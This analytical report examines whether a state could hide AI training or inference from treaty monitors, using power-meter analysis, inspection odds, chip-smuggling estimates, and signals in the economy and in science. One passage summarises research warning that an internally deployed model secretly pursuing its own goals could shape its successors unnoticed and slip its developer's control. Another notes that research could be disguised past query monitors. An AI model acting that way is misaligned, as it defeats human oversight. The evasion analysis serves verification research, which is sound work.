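*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train an AI model on the seabed. Training requires dense connections between chips and frequent repairs. One standard design for 8,192 chips needs 292 network switches, and many of the cables reach no further than about 50 metres. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, for example by cleaning a cable or plugging it back in. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state could train a frontier model underwater, and only if it accepted high costs and long delays.

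Teague and colleagues consider only training. Their main objection, the need for repairs, is much weaker for a site that only runs models. Each copy of the model needs just the few servers that hold its weights, so the other copies can keep working if one group of servers fails. Fewer repairs also mean fewer technicians who could report the site. Microsoft once left a sealed container with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1 per cent of them failed, although they contained no GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100.

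The site's internet connection can be modest too. A site with 1,000 chips and 5,000 agents would generate 250,000 tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, that is one megabyte a second, which a good household connection can carry. The files the agents read would add to the traffic, but monitors could not count on finding an unusually large data line.

Monitors also cannot find a site that only runs models by looking for one of the best signs of training, a steady rhythm in power use. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm, because new requests keep arriving while others finish. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a test for the training rhythm, but it has been tried only on simulated data.

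An inference site's power use over a day depends on who is using it. A site that serves office staff may be busy during working hours and quiet at night, like the office itself. A site running agents around the clock would draw nearly constant power, which is unusual for a commercial building.

### What electricity meters could show

Parshall examines whether electricity records could expose groups of 16 H100s. This is the most an owner could leave unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households.

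The method needs only the average load and the load factor from each meter. The load factor is the average load divided by the peak. A business that closes at night typically has a load factor of about 0.5, while chips that run day and night have one close to 1. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States draw more than 25 kilowatts on average. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged over 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If the same proportion held for all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 buildings to visit. An operator could run the chips for only half the day to look more like a business, but would get half as much work from them.

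Utilities can also look for hidden loads further up the grid. When 16 H100s switch on, the load jumps by 26 kilowatts. On a meter that serves about a megawatt of customers, ordinary daytime jumps are larger, but at night the chips' jump is seven to eight times the background variation. A utility can remove much of the background by subtracting the customers' meter readings from the reading on the line that supplies them.

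The utility in British Columbia used such comparisons to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. At the peak, according to Parshall, they were stealing it at some 4,000 sites, each of which drew roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. But theft creates a gap between the electricity a utility delivers and the amount it bills, and a cheater who paid for the electricity would leave no such gap.

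A cheater could also place the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, and finds about 235,000 suitable sites in the United States for a group of 16. The meter would no longer be enough to identify the right building, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden group, they would need roughly this many visits:

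Visits ≈ possible hosts × (1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ hidden groups))

A cheater who wants to complete a training run of 10^26 operations within two years needs about 130 groups, and inspectors could find one of them with fewer than 3,000 visits a year. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13 groups, so finding one would take about 24,000 visits a year. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Inspectors would need more visits if they sometimes failed to recognise a group when they saw it.

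By the same formula, smaller deployments take many more visits to find. To run a research staff of 1,000 agents, the cheater needs 200 chips, or 13 groups, and inspectors would again need about 24,000 visits a year for two years. If the cheater used 2,000 chips, they would need about 2,800 a year. If it used 100,000 chips in 6,250 groups, they would need fewer than 60 a year, and the cheater would also have trouble finding that many willing hosts.

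Two years may be too long to wait if the model is already in use. In the earlier example of a pause between two powers, about two months of warning time remained when the covert model was first used. Inspectors would have to make all 48,000 visits in those two months to find one of 13 groups.

Memory also limits how small the cheater can make each site. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at four bits per weight. The five-trillion-parameter model described earlier would need 32 chips at each site, doubling the site's power use and reducing the number of possible hosts.

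Parshall's calculations cover the American grid, leave out sites that generate their own power, and rely on honest meter readings. The last assumption is the most serious limitation, because a government that has secretly trained a model probably also controls its country's utilities and could falsify the records. Grid monitoring would therefore work best for a government policing its own companies. Against a cheating government, it would help only if the treaty let other parties install meters and send inspectors.

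### When the owner tries to hide the site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its computing, monitors cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They think a site at the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal, but they give no probability and say that researchers have not studied concealment enough.

To hide a computing site, a state could build it underground, disguise it as ordinary industry or generate its own electricity. Monitors can respond to each of these methods, but seldom from a distance. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up cooling machinery below ground, but only from nearby, so they are more useful for checking a suspicious place than for searching a country. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the state can close its airspace.

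There are also fewer places to hide a large computing site. A group of 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and only about 50 industrial sites in the United States use at least five times that much. Most of these are refineries, steel mills, chemical plants and similar facilities that already produce detailed records.

A computing site on the seabed is an extreme case. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts. Satellites would probably not detect the heat unless the water was shallow and calm. Underwater microphones might do slightly better, but analysts could struggle to identify the source of the noise. Construction would be much easier to detect. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a site needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues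 consider an underground or disguised site on land more likely.

Construction is a good time to find land sites too, but it ends before the model goes into use, and a small inference site might need no new building. Monitors who missed the construction can search old satellite images, as American analysts did after the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but they first need some idea of where to look.

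The remaining evidence would come from people and paperwork, because someone has to buy the chips, install transformers and cooling, and keep the servers running. Parshall estimates that a group of 16 chips needs about one repair visit a year, so 130 groups would keep one or two technicians busy full time. Electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff might also notice something unusual.

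### How many chips could a cheater hide?

Estimates of how much computing a cheater could hide range from about 10,000 H100e to more than a million, partly because they measure different things.

A researcher at MIRI gives the lowest figure, guessing that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under the institute's proposed agreement. This is the total for all unmonitored chips, which could be scattered among many owners. The researcher assumes that governments would be frightened enough of superintelligence to accept intrusive inspections.

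The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has estimated the most AI computing that China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Assuming that China began a year before a deal and both sides were competent, its 80 per cent range is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's total. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by a member of the project, gives the median as roughly 0.5 per cent and puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at around 20 per cent.

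A third estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which finds that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100e into China through 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips had been detected, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one probably sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

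Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the reported chips used in the first method. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. The other involves chips reportedly missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. An earlier estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, was somewhat lower, at 452,000 H100e, but its range overlaps heavily with Epoch AI's.

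Smuggled chips may not be hidden from an inspector. Selling them is legal inside China, dealers have advertised them openly, and many may now be in ordinary data centres that China would declare under a treaty. But the smuggling shows that manufacturers can lose track of hundreds of thousands of chips, which would make it easier for a government to keep some of them undeclared.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They expect researchers could trace most of the chips that have no publicly known owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

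| Estimate | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher | 10,000 to 500,000 H100e | All chips that escape monitoring under a strict agreement |
| AI Futures Project | 22,000 to 310,000 H100e at the end-2025 world stock | Chips China could divert without giving clear evidence |
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About a million chips | Chips that researchers could not trace to an owner |

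The second row applies the project's percentages to a world stock of about 22 million H100e, which follows from Epoch AI's statement that 660,000 was roughly 3 per cent of the total. The project's own scenario has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and the same percentages of that stock would come to between 200,000 and 2.8 million.

Even the lowest figure, 10,000 H100e, is 50 times what the cheater would need to run 1,000 research agents. A workforce of 500,000 agents would need 100,000 chips, which is within the first two ranges and close to the AI Futures Project's median of 110,000 for the 2025 stock. At the rates in the earlier example, only a use as large as replacing 10 million office workers would strain the supply.

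The monitors' job may get a little easier over time. The MIRI researcher expects hidden chips to wear out, and a working system for tracking new chips would make them hard to replace, but the researcher knows of no good estimate of how long this would take.

As the world's stock of AI computing grows, monitors must account for a larger share of it to rule out a hidden stock of a given size. To rule out 10,000 hidden H100e at the end of 2025, they would have had to account for 99.95 per cent of the world's AI computing. If the world had 200 million H100e, they would need to account for 99.995 per cent. Even in 2025, they would have had to account for 99.999 per cent to rule out the 200 chips that could run a small research staff.

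## What if the model is used only to build better AI?

A cheater that used its covert model only for AI research would give outsiders almost nothing to notice. The model would produce code, test results and eventually a better model, all of which could stay in the building where the cheater trained the original. The cheater could put off every other use until its lead was decisive.

This is the hardest case for the second-chance argument. The cheater still has to run the model, but needs no customers, factories, stolen data or foreign targets.

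### Research inside one building

Suppose the state in the opening example uses 200 of its 10,000 hidden chips to run 1,000 research agents. The agents think of changes to the training method, write the code and test each change by training small models on the other 9,800 chips. They combine the changes that work, train a successor and hand the research over to it. If the successor is a better researcher, the next round goes faster.

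Using the model to build better AI involves more training, so the building's power use would again show the regular pattern that inference lacks. Monitors would see this pattern only if they were already measuring the building's power use.

Legitimate companies also use models in this way. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined the practice in *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025. In it, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They argue that companies have a strong incentive to do this because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable staff. A company that automates their work can use its lead to get further ahead. It may then offer less to outside customers, to keep its advantage from competitors, and may never release some of its best models.

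Stix and colleagues describe two dangers. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could help design its successors unnoticed, and the company could lose control of it. Or the company could keep control and build up power undetected by outsiders. Their argument is based on incentives and companies' public forecasts, since outsiders know very little about internal deployment. They recommend that companies tell selected government agencies what their internal models can do. That could help a government supervise its own companies, but a government running a covert project would already know what its models can do and would not want to tell anyone else.

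### How much AI speeds up AI research

By late 2026 AI was already speeding up AI research considerably. The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

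METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Progress was 1.9 times as fast overall, and 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, which more productive employees do not supply.

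A project that moved 1.7 times as fast as its rivals would gain about eight months on them every year. Whether a cheater could do this depends partly on whether the treaty forbids using AI for research. If it does, only the cheater gets AI's help, but otherwise its rivals get the same help.

METR's study also suggests that detection would be difficult. METR's staff had access to a cooperative company's test scores and employees but could still only guess how much of the speed-up came from AI. Foreign analysts trying to detect a covert project would not have that access.

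### A covert project under Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, contains the most detailed scenario of such a project. The group calls the scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, and they require developers to publish their AI research. Permitted models gradually improve until they match top human experts, then the two governments hold them at that level while researchers work on safety.

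In one branch of the scenario, China diverts chips before the agreement starts and uses them for a covert project to build "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project, defines this as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group puts the chance of reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040 at roughly 10 per cent. It thinks the agreement is about five times as likely to collapse or badly weaken by then for any reason.

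The estimate depends mostly on computing power. The covert project has about 500,000 H100e. The world stock is about 200 million, around half of which goes to AI research. Before the agreement, a single leading company had about 30 times as much computing power as the project. If progress were proportional to computing power, the project would need 30 years to do what such a company could do in one.

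The scenario's dates are less extreme. A reader worked out that the covert project would reach TED-AI in about 2043 and superintelligence a year later, and asked why it would need more than ten years to finish what companies had been about to do in one year. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the covert project would have very little of it.

The second reason for the low estimate is that the project cannot easily use better models. By the mid-2030s, permitted models would be excellent AI researchers, but they would run only in data centres where monitors check what people ask of them, so the cheater would have to rely on its own, weaker model. One critic doubts these checks would be good enough. The group concedes in a footnote that a cheater could disguise research as harmless exchanges with a permitted model, and the critic points out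 that the plan includes no measurement of how much disguised research could get through.

The project's slowness also gives monitors more time to find it. If they had a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any given year, they would have a 75 per cent chance over 13 years but only 19 per cent over two. Anything that slowed the project down would therefore help monitors, even if it did not make the building any easier to find.

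All these numbers are uncertain. Larsen (2026), in *Additional research for Plan A*, writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that further work could improve the analysis a lot. A member of the team also wrote the essay that put the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at around 20 per cent. Overtaking the deal is not quite the same event as reaching TED-AI before 2040, but the higher estimate is still a reason not to treat the lower figure as precise.

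### What changed in November

The 10 per cent estimate also predates a large change in the group's forecasts. In August 2026 its most bullish forecaster gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one of them. On 10 November, largely because of METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that TED-AI would follow before 2028.

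The agreement in the scenario is not fully in place until 2030. It starts about a year before AI can replace the programmers at a leading company. A member of the group wrote in July that covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement started later than that. If the November forecasts are right and governments still take until 2030, a cheater could enter the agreement with a model that already does AI research without human help. The cheater might even have TED-AI. The long, slow period in which monitors were supposed to find the project would shrink or disappear.

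The cheater might not have to train the first model either. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies build a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and maybe the weights. With stolen weights, a covert project could start using the model immediately, and monitors would have no initial training run to detect.

The July estimate therefore best describes the risk under an agreement that starts early. If the agreement starts after AI can do most AI research, 10 per cent is probably much too low.

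### Could a better algorithm make up for missing chips?

Several critics think the group relies too heavily on computing. If someone discovers a much more efficient way to train AI, a small hidden cluster might be enough to build superintelligence, and under Plan A the discovery could be public.

Even ordinary progress could close much of the gap. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for training to a third each year, they would make up for a 30-fold shortage in just over three years. The covert project could then do what a leading company could have done when the agreement began.

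Plan A tries to prevent this by slowing research on algorithms and letting permitted models improve mainly through larger training runs. A cheater that copied the published methods would still not have 100 million chips. The group also expects companies to invest less in new methods if they have to publish them. One critic doubts that regulators could slow this research by more than half, because they would have to judge a constant stream of small improvements in many countries. If algorithms improved at half the usual rate, they would close the 30-fold gap in about six years, well before 2040.

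How much this helps a small project depends on whether new methods work without huge training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports evidence on both sides. An earlier study found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100e to come up with about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The hidden building in the opening example could run 1,250 experiments of that size at once. But people in the industry report that many ideas work in small tests and then fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations bring different gains at different scales. A covert project could find many promising ideas and still lack the chips to learn which ones were worth using. Three years is therefore probably too short an estimate for closing the gap.

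A sudden breakthrough would be more dangerous. One reader of Larsen's post assumes that the human brain does about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. On that assumption, 500,000 chips have the raw capacity of 500,000 brains, and the cheater lacks only a method that uses them as well as the brain does. The group answers that such breakthroughs are rare and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success.

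That record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from human researchers. At the rate in the earlier example, 500,000 H100e could run 2.5 million agents, far more than the number of researchers who have ever worked on the problem. If the agents could have original ideas, the slow progress of the past would be a poor guide to future progress.

### Would cheating pay even if the project failed?

The AI Futures Project concludes from its low estimate that a covert project would not be worth attempting. One reader disagreed, arguing that China would gain just from slowing the United States down. In this reader's view, China could sign the agreement, keep a covert project going and benefit whether or not the project succeeded.

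But the agreement slows the United States even if China complies. The secret project would add a small chance of victory, but also a chance of getting caught. If discovery ended the agreement, a country that was behind before it would have a lot to lose, because its rival could go back to racing with far more chips. The more China valued slowing the United States, the more reason it would have to avoid getting caught.

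The reader is right, though, that a low chance of success does not rule out an attempt. Suppose a covert project has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, a 60 per cent chance of being exposed and a 30 per cent chance of achieving nothing. It is worth attempting if victory is worth more than six times what the state would lose by getting caught. A decisive strategic advantage might well be worth that much to some governments, so the plan also depends on severe consequences for cheating. In the scenario, some of these come from what the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's data centres if the agreement broke down.

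Another critic of the plan thinks that governments alarmed enough about AI to sign such an agreement would not want to build superintelligence in secret. Someone replied that a frightened government could agree to a limit below superintelligence and still gain by secretly going slightly above it.

### Hidden chips during a shutdown

The same hidden cluster could matter much more under a stricter treaty. A member of the AI Futures Project made this point when a critic proposed destroying most AI chips and the factories that make them. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little strategic advantage, because they would add only 0.05 per cent to a world stock of 200 million and everyone would have access to excellent permitted AI. The advantage could be much larger after a shutdown, because nobody else would have anything comparable.

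The group member imagined a scenario in which this goes wrong. By 2040 the world has learned to live without advanced AI, and talks about restarting it safely are making no progress. Meanwhile, a covert project has made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient. It is a few years from fully automating AI research and could have superintelligence a few years later.

The critic was less worried, believing that AI chips mostly wear out after about five years of use and that a cheater could not replace them once the factories were gone. A 13-year project would need to replace all its chips twice. The critic also thought espionage had a better than 70 per cent chance of uncovering the project.

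Even a successful project would have to turn its AI into power. In a world without advanced robots or large data centres, the cheater would have to build them, and other countries would notice. Under Plan A, it might instead seize some of the enormous legal data centres and use existing robots and drones. The likelihood of being noticed while building is a good reply for any plan that depends on industry or weapons. It is a much weaker reply for codebreaking and hacking, which need no factories and which other countries would have to defend against without AI.

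### Researchers, insiders and experiments

If the covert model has no effects outside the facility where it is used, monitors have to look for the people and experiments behind it. Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on AI research. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against covert projects.

Monitors would have a fairly short list of people to watch. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier AI. Intelligence agencies could look for well-known researchers who stop publishing, leave their jobs without an obvious next one or move to a closed site. This worked in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

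A researcher's silence is weaker evidence of secret work when companies keep much of their research secret anyway. Under Plan A, researchers would have to publish, so one who stopped would stand out. A cheater could respond by recruiting recent graduates whom nobody was watching, or by having its experts keep up public careers alongside the secret work.

Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. It also lets any member request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member country. That country may not refuse, but no member has ever requested one. Scher suggests that agencies could also pose as recruiters or chip buyers for a secret project and see who accepts.

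Better lie detectors could make interviews much more useful. The AI Futures Project expects them to help rule out covert projects by 2040, and a member of the group puts the chance of getting them in such a scenario at about two-thirds. American intelligence agencies already test their staff with polygraphs, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. Scher's template is an American programme that pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For someone living under the cheating government, an offer of asylum for them and their family might matter more than money.

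Even so, such people may be very rare. At the rate of defection from the Soviet biological weapons programme, a project with 300 staff would have about a 2 per cent chance of producing a major defector in 13 years. If AI did most of the research and the project needed only 30 people, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent.

The project's experiments could expose it if it ran short of chips. A researcher who found a promising method on a small hidden cluster might want to test it in a large data centre, and nearly all of those would be under inspection. Scher proposes checking the code of training runs there for methods that nobody has published or declared. A new method with no known origin would give inspectors something specific to investigate. A cheater could avoid this check by never using a declared data centre, but that would slow its research.

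Better AI would weaken most of these methods. Scher points out that a covert project needs both experts and chips until AI can do the research, and only chips after that. Investigators would then have no missing scientists to look for and hardly any interviews worth holding. The people who still knew about the building would be mainly technicians, guards and a few officials, many of whom might not know what its computers were doing.

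## Would an undeclared AI capability show in the economy or in science?

Economic statistics would probably not reveal a covert model, because economists still struggle to measure the effects of AI that more than a billion people use openly. Outsiders would more easily notice a startling scientific result or a new weapon, but either could have many other causes. Monitors could reasonably treat such an anomaly as a reason to inspect, but rarely as grounds for an accusation.

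### Five possible signals

A cheater that used its model only for AI research could avoid all of these signals for years. The signals become relevant once the cheater wants money, products or weapons. The entries are rough judgements.

| Signal | Effect needed to stand out | Delay before outsiders see it | Can a state hide or fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and output | 2 percentage points of extra growth in a year | Months, with later revisions | Easily, since it compiles the figures |
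| Trading profits | 20 points above a fund's usual return in a year | Up to a year, or never for a private fund | Easily at home, less easily on foreign exchanges |
| Patents and papers | Several results beyond the reach of permitted AI | Weeks for papers, about 18 months for patents | Very easily, by not publishing |
| New weapons or drugs | One product that experts thought was years away | Years of development | Tests are hard to hide, but their origin is easy to disguise |
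| Hiring | A fall of well over 10 per cent in one kind of job | One to several months | Official figures easily, job advertisements less so |

The first two thresholds come from a simple rule. Random ups and downs partly cancel out over several years, so a small, steady effect eventually becomes visible. Suppose outsiders know what would have happened without the covert model, and count an effect as visible once it is twice as large as the remaining random variation. Then:

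Years of data needed ≈ (2 × normal yearly variation ÷ extra growth per year)²

If productivity growth normally varies by one percentage point from year to year, a model that added two points would stand out after one year. A model that added 0.7 points would take eight years to notice, and one that added 0.2 points would take a century.

By this standard, the hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, which could do the work of 270,000 to 2.7 million people, would be very hard to see. If that work were worth as much as the average worker's, it would raise output by 0.04 to 0.4 per cent in a country with 700 million workers, and by 0.2 to 1.7 per cent in one with 160 million. This rise would happen only once unless the cluster grew, so waiting for more data would not help.

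A secret AI model could earn money by trading, which needs no factories or customers. If a fund's returns normally vary by ten points a year, an extra five points a year would take 16 years to stand out, and outsiders would first have to see the accounts. Even spectacular returns need not arouse suspicion. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market* reports that Medallion, an American fund, averaged about 66 per cent a year before fees for three decades. Outsiders still know little about its methods.

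A state can choose not to publish its discoveries. Those it does publish are also becoming less suspicious, because permitted AI now produces remarkable science. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. If a rival's institute announced something similar, it might well have used a permitted model.

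Weapons and drugs are harder to hide because someone has to test them. But a surprising weapon would not by itself show that a covert model was used, since surprising weapons appeared long before such models were a possible explanation. In 2021 China tested a hypersonic glider that flew around the world before approaching its target. American officials were openly astonished, though ordinary engineering was enough to explain it.

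Governments can also withhold economic data when the figures are embarrassing. In August 2023 China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate, which had just reached a record 21.3 per cent. It resumed five months later with a new definition that left out students. If a government withheld data to hide a covert model, outsiders could not distinguish this from an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

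### Openly used AI as a test

American economists have good data on a country where AI is used widely and openly. If they can't isolate its effects, foreign analysts have little hope of isolating those of a smaller, secret deployment.

The economist Chad Syverson reviewed the productivity figures in August for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a Washington think tank. Output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022. Syverson doubts that AI started the acceleration, because it began when investment in AI was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and founding companies unusually often as the pandemic eased. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve likewise think the pickup mostly has older causes and that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity so far.

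If AI were responsible for the growth in productivity, productivity should have risen most in the sectors that use AI most. Syverson found a link of this kind, but it was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakens the correlation, because its productivity rose a lot although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns that excluding it is statistically risky. An analyst who already suspected a rival of cheating would be tempted to exclude, in the same way, cases that didn't fit the suspicion.

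The clearest sign comes from one sector, information, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that output per worker there grew by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 per cent in the whole economy. But this sector usually grows quickly, averaging 7.68 per cent a year since 2010, and it employs only 1.8 per cent of workers. Some of the extra growth may also come from selling computing to AI companies rather than from using AI. The St. Louis Fed says only that an AI effect is possible. Its article appeared on 22 October with data to the end of June, so this tentative signal was already nearly four months old.

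AI's effects are hard to see in economic data partly because national accounts have no separate entry for AI. In *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, compares industries instead. Its main model linked AI to higher productivity and less use of labour, but the results were less robust in a second model that assumed a different date for when AI became widespread.

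A country could be gaining a lot from a covert model while its official productivity looked disappointing. When companies adopt a major new technology, they spend heavily on training staff and reorganising work. Accountants record the expense but not the value of what the company has learned, so measured productivity falls below true productivity. Syverson and two co-authors found that this gap can last well over a decade.

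Employment data are more detailed but still ambiguous. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs, mainly because companies were hiring fewer of them. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. They describe the gap but do not claim that AI caused it.

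*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a government survey and found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. It had to compare summers only with other summers, because the rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. The pandemic also made it hard to choose a normal year for comparison. The result does not contradict the payroll study, which measured employment in particular jobs, but an analyst who had seen only one of the two could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

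Carollo and colleagues point to economic changes that economists can confidently attribute to AI: a surge of investment in data centres, fast-growing revenue at AI companies and higher prices for memory chips. Together with higher software prices, the rise in memory chip prices has been large enough to push up overall inflation. But these effects come from building data centres and selling AI. A cheater that ran a covert model on chips it already owned would cause no investment boom and have no AI revenue to report.

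Companies also talk openly about AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that they increasingly mention it when they explain productivity gains to investors. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 executives. Most firms had made only shallow use of AI, mainly through subscriptions, which helps explain why the national figures have moved so little. The users of a covert model would not answer such a survey honestly.

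The hidden cluster has less than half a per cent of the AI computing power the world had at the end of 2025. A cheater could partly make up for this with a much better model, or it could concentrate its agents in one industry, where a jump might be visible. Outsiders would still have to rule out permitted AI as the cause.

### How serial numbers revealed German tank production

Analysts have sometimes measured hidden production very accurately when they had the right kind of evidence. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how Allied estimates of German industry went wrong at first. Secret sources and interrogations produced so many contradictory reports that analysts could find support for almost any figure, so they fell back on whatever seemed reasonable.

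In early 1943, economists at the American embassy in London began to study the markings on captured equipment. They started with about 2,000 tyres, many from aircraft shot down over Britain. Each tyre had a serial number and two letters for the month and year of manufacture. The company Fulda, for instance, used the twelve letters of FULDA MUNSTER for the twelve months. Once the economists had worked out the codes, they could calculate how many tyres a company had made each month. The first sample was only about 0.3 per cent of all the tyres, but it gave monthly figures for five producers that made over 70 per cent of German tyres.

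They then collected about 1,200 chassis numbers from tanks, log books and repair records. In the simplest version of the problem, a factory numbers its tanks from 1 to an unknown total N, and the Allies capture k of them at random. The highest number they see is M. On average, the gap above M should be about as long as the gaps between the numbers below it, and those average (M − k) ÷ k. Adding one such gap to M gives the formula in *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024):

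N ≈ M × (1 + 1/k) − 1

If the Allies had ten numbers and the highest was 232, the estimate would be 254. Actual estimates were harder to make because German officials gave each producer blocks of numbers and left some unused.

According to Statistical Consultants Ltd, conventional intelligence had put German production at around 1,400 tanks a month between June 1940 and September 1942. The estimate from serial numbers was 246, and German records later showed 245. Other popular accounts give slightly different figures, but in all of them the statistical estimate is close to the actual figure.

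The method worked because German factories numbered their products in order, for their own convenience, and the Allies kept capturing samples. A covert model's outputs have no serial numbers. Inspectors might be able to use the numbers on seized chips to estimate how many a smuggler had moved, but not to learn how the chips were used. A government that expected anyone to check the numbers could also scramble them.

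### How large was the Soviet economy?

American intelligence found the Soviet economy as a whole much harder to assess. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, recalls that the first head of the agency's economic research wanted to judge a rival's military strength, and even its intentions, from its resources.

After the Soviet collapse, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the CIA of having misled presidents for decades. He said the agency had portrayed the Soviet economy as about three times its real size and had missed its decline. In *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that most of this criticism is wrong. In the late 1950s the CIA did expect rapid Soviet growth, but in January 1964 it reported that growth had dropped from between 6 and 10 per cent a year in the 1950s to less than 2.5 per cent in 1962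 and 1963. By the mid-1960s the slowdown was common knowledge among specialists.

Trachtenberg is less sure about the size of the Soviet economy. In 1984 the CIA estimated Soviet output at 55 per cent of America's. If this was three times too high, as Moynihan claimed, the true figure was about 18 per cent. Trachtenberg thinks the CIA's estimates were probably too high but finds only weak evidence that they were so far off. Economists were still debating the question years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

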